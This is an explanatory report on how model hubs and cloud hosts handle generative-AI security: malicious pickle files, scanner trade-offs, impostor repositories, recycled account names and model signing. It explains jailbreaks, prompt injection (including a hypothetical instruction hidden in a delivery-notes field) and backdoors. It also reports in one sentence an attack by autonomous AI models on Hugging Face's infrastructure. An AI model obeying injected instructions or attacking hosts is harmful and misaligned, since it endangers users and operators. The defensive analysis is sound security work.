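# Security responsibilities of cloud providers and model-hosting platforms for vulnerabilities in generative AI

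## Who hosts generative AI and what can go wrong there

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its maker sets by training it on data. Running it takes specialised chips and software, and most organisations that use generative AI do not own enough of either. They download a model from a public site, buy answers from a cloud company's service, or rent machines and install a model themselves. A host is any organisation that stores, serves or runs generative AI models for others. The security of a chatbot or coding tool therefore depends on its host as well as on the people who built it.

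A typical product involves four parties. The model developer trains the model or substantially modifies someone else's. The host stores or runs the model. The application developer builds the product, and the user types into it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, lists eight roles in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). It separates whoever operates the serving software from whoever owns the underlying machines. One company often does both jobs, and "host" here covers both.

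### Three kinds of host

A model hub is a site where people publish and download model files. The best-known is Hugging Face. According to NVIDIA, more than 18 million people share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets there, and more than 200,000 companies use it to look for models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.1 million models on the site in January 2026. If the two counts are comparable, the hub gained well over 3,000 models a day in the following eight months, too many for anyone to review by hand. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase had not closed by 4 December and was expected to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face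 Deal* (2026). US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

A managed model service runs the models, so customers don't have to handle the machines, and sells access through an interface. Customers send text, receive text back, and pay by volume. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and the model catalogue in Microsoft's Azure work this way. Bedrock offers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that the number of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) passing through Bedrock had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year.

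Rented compute is the oldest of these businesses. A cloud provider rents out machines or accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic, and the customer installs and runs its own model on them. Amazon's version is EC2. The scale of this business is harder to measure because cloud companies run their own services on the same chips they rent out, but two figures give a rough idea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts NVIDIA's data-centre sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at $60.1 billion for the quarter that ended in late October, with another $47.5 billion going to a group that mixes smaller AI clouds with industrial and corporate buyers. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on a call that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14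 seconds. That is about 6,000 a day, an unknown share of which serves Bedrock. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy also thinks Bedrock could grow as large as EC2. If this seller's forecast comes true, much AI work will run on software that the host, not the customer, installs and patches.

The kind of host matters for security because each handles a different part of the model's life. A hub stores model files and sees little of what people do with them afterwards. A managed service loads and runs the files, and passes every request and answer through its own software. A company that only rents out machines knows much less about what its customers run on them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a compute provider can probably use billing records and basic data on hardware use to tell whether a customer is training a large model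 or serving a finished one. It cannot confirm what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

The three kinds describe services, and one company may sell several. Amazon sells both Bedrock and EC2. Most people know Hugging Face for its hub, but CoSAI classifies its enterprise product as a managed platform, alongside Bedrock and Vertex AI. What Hugging Face should be able to detect therefore depends on which of its services is meant.

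### Four classes of vulnerability

Harmful code in model files is the risk closest to ordinary malware. Many models come as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. New model designs also often need new code to work at all. If a research group invents a different way of representing word order, for example, the weights are useless without the Python code that applies them, so the group publishes both. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open-weight model, as an example. When a user loads it through Hugging Face's standard library and sets an option called "trust_remote_code" to true, the library downloads Python files from the model's page and runs them with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. The study examined around 45,000 repositories containing such custom code on five hubs.

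An attacker can cause this by uploading a doctored copy of a popular model as an "improved" version, hijacking a respected author's account, or tampering with the files on their way to the user. A careless author can cause a milder form by leaving passwords or insecure code in the repository that someone else then exploits. The hub is in the best position to detect the problem because it has the file before anyone downloads it, but customers can inspect the file too. To fix it, the author can replace the file or the hub can remove it, though neither step affects copies that users have already downloaded.

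The next class covers flaws in the shared machines and the serving software. A host puts many customers, called tenants, on the same equipment. An inference server, such as vLLM, is the program that loads a model and answers tenants' requests to it. A bug in that server, or in the isolation between tenants, could let one customer read another's conversations or take over the machine. The makers of the software introduce such bugs, the host may add its own through bad configuration, and a hostile tenant or an outsider exploits them. Attackers also target hosts themselves. The Tribune's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for USD 12.93 billion* recounts an attack by autonomous OpenAI models on Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. On a managed service, normally only the host can see such a flaw in operation or install the fix. On rented compute, the provider looks after the hardware and the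 isolation between tenants, while the customer, who chose and installed the inference server, has to patch it.

Other weaknesses lie in the model's own behaviour, and virus scanners cannot find them because there is no malicious program to detect. Three such weaknesses recur throughout the literature on AI security.

- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse, for example a request for dangerous instructions dressed up as a scene from a novel.
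- A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model follows as if they came from its user or operator.
- A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, say a particular phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different victims, though people sometimes lump them together. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer or operator by getting the model to break their rules. CoSAI cites a similar case, in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. In a prompt injection, the user may be innocent, and the attacker is whoever wrote the malicious text that the model reads, such as an email.

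Susceptibility to jailbreaks and injections arises during training, usually against the model developer's wishes, whereas a backdoor has to be planted by someone who can influence the training or its data. Anyone who can send requests to a model can look for jailbreaks, and a host that runs the model can test it before offering it to customers. Backdoors are much harder to detect because the tester has to find the trigger or some trace of it in the weights. Changing the model's behaviour requires retraining, which the model developer can do but most hosts will not do to someone else's model. The host can filter requests and answers or withdraw the model, and the application developer can limit the damage by restricting what the model can access.

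The last and most ordinary class is errors in the customer's own set-up. For example, a programmer might publish an access key by mistake, forget to turn a content filter back on after testing, or give a chatbot permission to read an entire database. The customer causes these errors and must correct them. The provider of a managed service can detect that a customer has switched off the service's own filter, but it cannot know that the chatbot was never supposed to have access to home addresses.

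This class overlaps with the others. A developer who sets "trust_remote_code" to true for an unknown model, and so runs harmful code from a file, has made a set-up error and is also the victim of an attack. Siddiq and colleagues found widespread reliance on unsafe defaults across the hubs and persistent confusion among developers about what running remote code implies. When thousands of customers make the same mistake, the party that designed the option is partly responsible, and only that party can correct the mistake for everyone at once.

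### Risks that spread across a platform

A platform-wide risk is a flaw or attack that can affect many models or customers because they share a host. For example, a bug in an inference server that serves ten thousand firms is a platform-wide risk, but a single firm's overly broad database permission is not.

Shared software is the most obvious source of risk. Customers of one managed service depend on the same serving programs, and people who download from one hub tend to load models with the same library. Storage and delivery are also sources of risk. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a model's code on a mirror site or in a cache (a stored copy that saves a second download). Everyone who loads from that copy runs the attacker's version, and checking the original page won't reveal the change.

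Customers also share models. Developers rarely train a model from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little further on examples of their task, and the new model can inherit the original's weaknesses. One jailbreak may therefore work on products from unrelated companies. Market concentration may make this worse. According to Millward, Jassy expects that within two or three years, six to eight models will be capable of handling at least 95 percent of workloads. He meant this as an argument for choice, since customers could switch between models, but it also implies that a weakness in any one of them would appear in a sizeable share of all AI products.

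The remaining source is shared trust signals. Someone choosing among three million models looks for shortcuts, and a hub supplies download counts, verified badges and the author's reputation. These reflect what other customers did. If those customers also relied on download counts, a popular model may have had very little inspection. An attacker who hijacks a popular account also gains its reputation. Siddiq and colleagues argue that high download counts lead users to dismiss warnings. Their argument is part of a threat model, which describes how an attack could happen, so it shows that such an attack is plausible but not how often it occurs.

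### An example: the retailer's chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries. A large laboratory has released an open-weight model. A small company has fine-tuned it on customer-service conversations and published the result on a hub, where it has been downloaded 400,000 times. The retailer's programmers try the fine-tuned model on a laptop, then load it into a managed model service that accepts customers' own models. They write the chatbot's standing instructions and connect it to the order database. By now six parties each know something about this chatbot.

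| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (original model developer) | Training data; results of its own safety tests | That the retailer exists; how the fine-tuning changed the model |
| Small company (second model developer) | The examples it added; any trigger it planted | What the laboratory trained on; who runs its model |
| Hub | The uploading account; the history of the files; the number of downloads | What the model does once it has left the site |
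| Managed model service | The files it loaded; who pays; the timing and volume of requests, and their text where contract and settings allow | How the model was trained; which records the retailer regards as private |
| Retailer (application developer) | The standing instructions; the database permissions; customers' complaints | What is in the weights; what happens to other tenants |
| Shopper (user) | One conversation | Nearly everything else |

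If a stranger obtains a customer's home address, any of the four classes could explain the leak. Code in the model file may have run on that first laptop and copied the database password. The inference server may have sent part of one conversation to another tenant. Someone may have hidden an instruction in the "notes for the driver" box of an order, and the chatbot followed it. Or the retailer may have given the chatbot the whole customer table, so the stranger only had to ask for the address.

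CoSAI analyses a case close to the third explanation, in which a prompt injection extracts private data from a customer-facing chatbot. It holds the model developer accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, the platform for isolating tenants to contain the damage, the application developer for checking inputs and limiting data access, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. If the parties have not agreed on these responsibilities beforehand, CoSAI expects the model developer to blame the configuration, the cloud provider to blame its customer, and the application team to cite the model's limits.

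The allocation is sensible, but it depends on knowing what caused the problem, and in the retailer's case nobody knows yet. The retailer can check its own permissions and read the driver notes, but it cannot examine the inference server. The service that can examine the server has no reason to do so until somebody complains. The hub may later learn that the model file contains malicious code, but it will not know that the retailer's chatbot is running a copy.

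Only the permission error would be a problem for the retailer alone. If the inference server leaked data, the managed service has to work out which other tenants were exposed. If the file was malicious, the hub can report how often it was downloaded, and the managed service can check whether its other customers have loaded the same file. If the model is unusually easy to fool, all other applications built on it are exposed too, and the laboratory that could retrain it has no list of users to warn.

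## Scanning uploaded models for harmful code

Hugging Face scans everything people upload for harmful code, but it mostly labels suspicious files rather than blocking them. Caution is reasonable because harmful files are so rare that most alarms are false, even with a good scanner.

### Why opening a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving an object, such as a trained model, to disk. The file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in order when someone loads the file. One kind of instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another runs that function on values supplied in the file. In a harmless model, the function might arrange a list of numbers into a table. But the format allows almost any function, including the one that passes commands to the operating system, so whoever writes the file can make the computer that loads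 it do nearly anything its owner could do. These instructions run while the model is loading, before anyone uses it.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates public warnings about the pickle format to 2011. The format spread anyway because it saves almost any Python object with no extra work and because PyTorch, the main library for building models, adopted it. The paper's March 2025 survey found pickle files in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Repositories that offered their models only in pickle format together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

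The other route is the repository code behind the "trust_remote_code" option. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.7%. Any programmer can read this code, unlike the instructions in a pickle file, and it runs only if the user agrees, but neither safeguard protects people much in practice. Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought the option only let the library read a model's description. Others wanted to stop being asked, and requested that the code be added to the official library.

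### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to take the instructions out of model files. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, shape and number type of each table in the model, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and never runs a function from the file, because the format has no way to specify one. Hugging Face says the security company Trail of Bits has audited safetensors.

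The safetensors format does nothing about repository code, which models with unusual designs still need. It also doesn't remove backdoors in a model's weights, since these consist only of numbers. Many authors who convert a model keep the old pickle file next to the new one, and Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories that offer both. They also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file recording the training settings, although the developers of all three original models had released them in safetensors. The retailer's chatbot could easily have started as a clean model from the laboratory and gained a pickle file from the small company that fine-tuned it.

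Other formats are harder to classify. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) classified 15 formats and knew of no way to inject code through GGUF, a format designed for loading and running language models quickly. However, JFrog, which sells a model scanner, lists GGUF among the formats that can run code when a model answers a request. A hub that exempts "safe" formats from scanning would have to keep rechecking its list.

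### What happens to a file on Hugging Face

Suppose the small company uploads its fine-tuned model as a pickle file. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit (a saved change to the repository) triggers a scan of every file.

ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, compares the uploaded file with known malware. For a long time it did not cover pickle attacks, but Cisco has since extended it to detect risky code in common PyTorch and pickle files. A separate pickle scan reads the file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. Hugging Face displays this list next to the file and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

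A third program, TruffleHog, searches the repository for passwords and access keys that the uploader left there by mistake. This mainly protects the uploader, but it also protects people who trust the uploader's account, because an attacker with a leaked key can publish files from it.

Outside companies then add their own scan results. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, joined in October 2024 and checks for pickle, Keras and other exploits. JFrog's scanner tries to work out what any code in the file would do, since Hugging Face has found that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". VirusTotal, an online malware-scanning service, joined in October 2025. Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads* explains that users see VirusTotal's result before they download a file, with a link to a public report if it finds something.

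These scan results are less independent than they look. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding support for picklescan, the tool behind Hugging Face's own pickle scan. If two scans use the same list of dangerous functions, agreement between them is only slightly stronger evidence than a single result.

Hugging Face labels each file "ok" or "infected" unless the scan is pending or has failed. One unsafe file produces a warning for the whole repository. Hugging Face then advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears safe again. Its documentation describes no step that blocks downloads. Hugging Face does remove malicious models, but usually after someone complains. CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the scanner missed two malicious models, which Hugging Face took down soon after a security company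 reported them.

Companies can pay for automatic blocking. JFrog sells a gateway between a company and the hub that blocks high-risk models, and Protect AI offers something similar to Guardian customers. A programmer at a firm without a gateway has only the badge on the model's web page, and might not see it, because a script can load a model by name without anyone opening the page.

### The other hubs

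Hugging Face does far more than its competitors. Siddiq and colleagues compared the documented safeguards of five platforms as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Checks on upload | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automated scans | File badges and page warnings |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | None documented | Community guidelines |
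| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | None documented | A warning after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | Maintainers review each contribution | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | None documented | A prompt before the code runs |

A hub marked "None documented" may still scan without announcing it. OpenMMLab uses the strictest method in the table, but it has only 16 repositories to review. No hub in the comparison fully isolates a repository's custom code while it runs.

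Siddiq and colleagues also ran four analysis programs over the Python files that could run during loading. Three of them, Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep, detect careless coding rather than deliberately harmful code, so their results are not a count of dangerous models. Bandit flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code (7.7%), but 78% of its findings there concerned "assert" statements, which programmers use to check their own assumptions and which are at worst sloppy. CodeQL flagged 5.2%, almost always for a kind of comparison that could in theory leak a secret through its timing. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, and its findings are more worrying because the most common ones concerned unsafe handling of pickle files and code that executes text as a program, both of which an attacker could exploit.

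The fourth program, YARA, comes closest to testing for malice because it compares files with the signatures of known malware. It matched 7.0% of the repositories, but 82.5% of those matches were for a 3D-graphics file format, and the next most common were for signs of virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that YARA was mostly detecting particular file types, with no clear evidence of embedded malware.

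In tests, the scanners that hubs use on model files, including ClamAV and PickleScan, also reported nothing in the Python code that runs at loading. This is only mildly reassuring, because such scanners mainly examine the saved model and do little to check the code beside it.

### Forbidden lists, permitted lists and test runs

Most scanners check the functions that a file would import against a list of forbidden ones. This is fast and needs no special equipment. But it misses harmful functions that aren't on the list, and Python and its add-on libraries contain too many functions for anyone to list every dangerous one. It can also flag harmless files, because many functions are harmful only when used in certain ways.

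The standard example of a function that triggers false positives is "getattr", which looks up part of an object by name. Zhao and colleagues found that it made up 91.2% of the risky calls in their survey of Hugging Face, and they found no malicious uses of it. JFrog found a harmless test file whose name indicated that any detection would be a false positive. Hugging Face's scanners flagged the file for using "getattr".

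Scanners can improve on this by examining what the functions would do together. Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, which turns a suspicious file back into readable code and traces how data flows through it, for example from a store of passwords to a network connection. They ran it on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found malicious code in 91 of 705,991 models, though manual review showed that some of these were researchers' demonstrations.

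A loader with a permitted list runs only the functions on that list and refuses everything else. PyTorch has used a loader of this kind by default since version 2.6. It stopped all 84 harmful files in a test collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled, but it also refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones. They also found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories held at least one model that this loader would reject.

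Refusals on this scale push people back to less safe methods. The makers of flair, a text-analysis library, turned off the restricted loader because their models need functions that aren't on its list. Anyone who loads flair's widely used model for finding names in English text then has to rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which marks some of the file's functions as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to confirm that the model was harmless.

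PickleBall, their own tool, automates that reading. It analyses the library that produced a model, works out which functions a genuine model from that library would need, and creates a list of permitted functions in under 30 seconds. It still stopped every harmful file and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. The failures were concentrated in a few libraries. For example, only 15 of 51 models from the current version of YOLO, a popular image-recognition library, would load. A permitted list also cannot guarantee that nobody will find a harmful use for the functions on it.

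The remaining approach is to run the file on an isolated machine and watch its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Disguised code still has to make these calls to steal a password, because it must open the file that holds the password and send the password elsewhere. However, harmful code may not run during the test, because it may need a different operating system, a missing software package or a particular input. Harmful calls can also be hard to spot, since loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of system calls.

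Published studies have got harmful files past the scanners in current use.

### ModelShield

ModelShield, described in Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), is the largest recent trial of the test-run approach. It first identifies which of 36 formats a file uses. Because some harmful code runs only during inference, it also generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model. It then loads and runs the model in a separate process with limits on time and memory.

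ModelShield deals with the noise by tracking which step caused each system call. Small wrappers around the library's functions mark when loading and answering begin. A monitor inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, records the calls and ties each one to its step, even if the model has started other programs in between. ModelShield then compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. A model that opens a sensitive file usually matches a pattern only if it also does something with the contents, such as sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

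Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, but described only two as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes and gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. It had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield found it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers.

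The other 39 look mostly like tests. At least 34 have names containing "bypass", "test" or "poc" (proof of concept), and three accounts uploaded 19 of the 41. Protect AI runs a bounty programme that rewards people for finding new weaknesses in model files, which probably explains some of these uploads. It may also explain why the scans found no malicious files on the other hubs. At Hugging Face's rate, 40,000 models should have yielded about 16 malicious files but fewer than one piece of real malware, so finding none is very weak evidence that ModelScope and Kaggle are safer.

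The table puts these finds beside the results on Kellas and colleagues' test collection, which Ali and Case reused.

| Tool | Method | Harmful files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or refused (of 252) | Share of the 41 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 9 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | 5 | 16 | 56% |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list | 2 | 91 | 93% |
| Fickling | Both kinds of list | 82 | 252 | 80% |
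| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted list | 0 | 95 | Not tested |
| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 0 | 51 | Not tested |
| DynaHug | Test run | 0 | 252 | 12% at most |
| ModelShield | Test run | 37 | 0 | 100% |

Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, did badly on the test collection because it could not read PyTorch's packaging. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the company's work to adapt the tool for AI models. DynaHug flagged every file in the collection, harmful or not, and could have caught at most 5 of the 41.

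The last column overstates ModelShield's performance because it includes only the 41 files that ModelShield found. It also puts ModelScan and PickleScan at a disadvantage, since the names of several test files indicate that they were built to defeat those two scanners. A subset of 10,000 models provides a fairer comparison. Ali and Case ran the four scanners that read files without executing them on this subset, then inspected by hand everything the scanners flagged. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Eight is a small number, but the result suggests that the true total in the large scan was higher than 41.

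ModelShield missed 37 files in the test collection, though some count as misses only under a broad definition. Twenty-three of them ran and did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Another four were broken and one was mislabelled. Of the remaining nine, five needed missing software, and ModelShield caught them once Ali and Case had installed it. The last four targeted Windows, which ModelShield does not run, and would matter to a retailer whose programmers use Windows laptops.

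ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds to scan a model, not counting the download, and finished 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. One copy can process about 4,900 models a day, which is more than the average number of new models Hugging Face has been gaining daily, though a hub would also have to rescan models whenever they change. A hundred copies would take about six days to scan the three million models already on Hugging Face. The hub would also have to contain any hostile code, because scanning a model runs its code on the hub's own machines.

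Ali and Case also found that Hugging Face's malware scanner had flagged six of the 41 and part of a seventh. All seven were still online in September 2026, including the real malware that sent information to outside servers. The scanner had missed all 12 files that were gone by then. Nine of those belonged to a single account, whose owner may have deleted them. The remote-control malware disappeared within two days of Ali and Case reporting it. This suggests that a report from a person is more likely to get a file removed than a warning from the hub's own scanner.

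ModelShield kept running until 19 August and scanned 224,164 more models. It found 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real malware. It detected one of these within an hour of upload, but the file had already been downloaded 126 times. A label that appears after a day would come too late for many users.

### False alarms and automatic blocking

Why not simply block whatever a scanner flags? Suppose that a share *p* of files is harmful, and that a scanner catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The share of its alerts that are right is then

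*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A scanner that caught all 41 malicious files among 105,000 on Hugging Face but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,050 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct. That percentage depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless files wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,248 | 0.8% |
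| 1% | 1,050 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 28% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 80% |

Current scanners are near the top of this table. In the subset of 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious, so 98.6% were false alarms. JFrog had earlier claimed that more than 96% of the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning marked "unsafe" were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner and had an incentive to choose an unflattering number, but the later count suggests that it was not exaggerating.

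ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but that is too few files to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 1% would have about an 8% chance of raising none on a sample that size. To be confident that the rate is below 0.1%, Ali and Case would need to scan about 3,000 files that they knew to be harmless and get no false alarms.

Deleting every flagged file automatically would therefore be a bad policy. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a hub would delete about 1,050 harmless models to remove 41 others, two of which were real attacks. A hub could instead hold flagged files until someone reviews them. The 105,000 models arrived over six weeks, so 1,091 alerts would come to 26 a day, which a few reviewers could manage. The four scanners combined would produce about 140 alerts a day, which would require a dedicated team. ModelShield could shorten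 the queue by running flagged files before reviewers see them. A hub could also release safetensors files immediately if the repository contains no custom code.

Labelling also has drawbacks. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argues that users learn to ignore the word. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* also warns that some models Hugging Face labels "Dangerous" are harmless, and that some malicious models do not have the label. Labelling a model instead of blocking it spares honest publishers harm, but a label that is usually wrong gives users very little protection.

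Protect AI would reject part of this calculation. It treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because a harmful program can be made to look innocent. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. That is about 3.7%, nearly a hundred times ModelShield's rate. Most of those alerts are correct by Protect AI's definition, because the files can run code, so the disagreement is about whether a model file should be able to run code at all.

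### Banning pickle

The simplest rule would be to refuse pickle files. All 41 cases ModelShield found were in pickle or in formats that can contain it, so a ban on new pickle uploads would have stopped them all without relying on a scanner to determine the author's intentions.

A ban that also covered existing pickle files would do a lot of damage. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were available only as pickle, and so were more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Many could probably be converted. PyTorch's restricted loader accepts everything in about 85% of the popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, which suggests that these contain little besides numbers and standard PyTorch parts. The other 15% were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Developers of older models may no longer maintain them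 and so may not convert them. If the hub did the conversion, it would be distributing files that the developers had never made or tested.

A ban that applies only to new uploads is easier to justify, because the developers of leading language models already publish in safetensors. It would mainly affect libraries whose models contain more than numbers. The clearest examples are YOLO, flair and the speech library PyAnnote, because PyTorch's loader rejected all of their models in Kellas and colleagues' tests. YOLO's current version and PyAnnote together had about 71 million downloads a month. The developers of these libraries would have to separate the numbers from the code, and users would have to get the code elsewhere, ideally from an official library that people have reviewed.

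Attackers would also adapt to a ban on pickle. Fifteen of the 91 malicious models that MalHug found used Keras, another format that can carry code, and the ban would not affect the Python files in 36,697 repositories. A ban would still help, because users must agree before those Python files run, while code in a pickle file runs without their agreement.

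## Checking who published a model and which model is served

People are more willing to run a repository's code if they think a well-known company wrote it. A malware scan cannot verify who wrote the code, or whether a managed service is running the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one. Careful customers can investigate both questions, but only the host controls the account names and knows which model file it loaded, so only the host can answer them for all customers.

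### Impostors and recycled names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). By 7 May an imitation called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but added instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker kept the harmful commands on a separate public website, and so could change them without editing the repository.

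The repository reached first place with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the download count is not a reliable count of victims. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns, most often a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, uploaded on 24 April, that fetched commands from the same web address.

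Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it, but Hugging Face already had the data on the accounts, the likes and the six earlier repositories. It could at least review by hand the few repositories that reach the top of the trending list, where an impostor does the most damage.

Customers cannot tell from the page that an account has been hijacked, because the name, followers and badge are all genuine. The hub, however, can ask for a second proof of identity when someone uploads from an unfamiliar machine.

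An author's name on Hugging Face can also pass to someone else. Programs fetch a model by its author and title, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that after an author deletes its account, anyone can register the name and put a different model at the old address. Programs that request the old model then receive the new one.

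If the author deleted its models along with the account, those programs fail until an attacker uploads a replacement under the old name, and somebody may investigate the failure. But sometimes an author transfers its models to another account first, for example after a company takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. An attacker who registers the old name overrides the redirect, and the programs start using the attacker's model without interruption.

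Unit 42 tried this on two managed services that offer models from Hugging Face. It searched Vertex AI's catalogue for models whose authors' accounts no longer existed, registered one of the names, and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to Unit 42's servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to its container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gave them a foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They also found reusable names on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and in thousands of open-source projects.

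After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. Unit 42 describes no comparable change at Microsoft or Hugging Face and warns that the risk remains. If Google's daily scan only checks whether the author exists, it may also miss an attacker who registers a name within hours of its release. Hugging Face could prevent this by permanently retiring the name of any account whose models other people have downloaded. Some new users would have to choose another name, which seems a minor inconvenience.

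### Badges and fixed versions

According to Unit 42, the green check mark that Vertex AI puts next to some Hugging Face models means Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI. Models whose authors had deleted their accounts had also passed this check. A badge for verified organisations is more useful because it ties an account to a real company, but it doesn't show that anyone has examined the files or that the company still controls the account.

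Requesting a specific version of a model gives better protection against recycled names. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system that labels each saved version with an identifier computed from its contents. A programmer who includes this identifier in the download request gets that exact version or an error. An attacker who takes over the name cannot in practice make a different model with the same identifier, so the retailer's chatbot would fail to load rather than load the attacker's file.

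However, someone who pins the version of an impostor's model will get the same malware every time. Pinning also blocks the author's later fixes until someone approves a newer version. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning a model and then keeping a private copy. It also advises companies to search their code for old model names, including in comments and default settings.

A managed service could pin each model's version for all its customers by recording the version it tested and refusing any other. In Unit 42's demonstrations, both services fetched whatever model was currently published under the name.

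### Signatures

A cryptographic signature lets users check a model's publisher without relying on the hub. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
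2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, or logs in through an identity provider and signs without having to keep a key.
3. The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.
4. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks who signed it.

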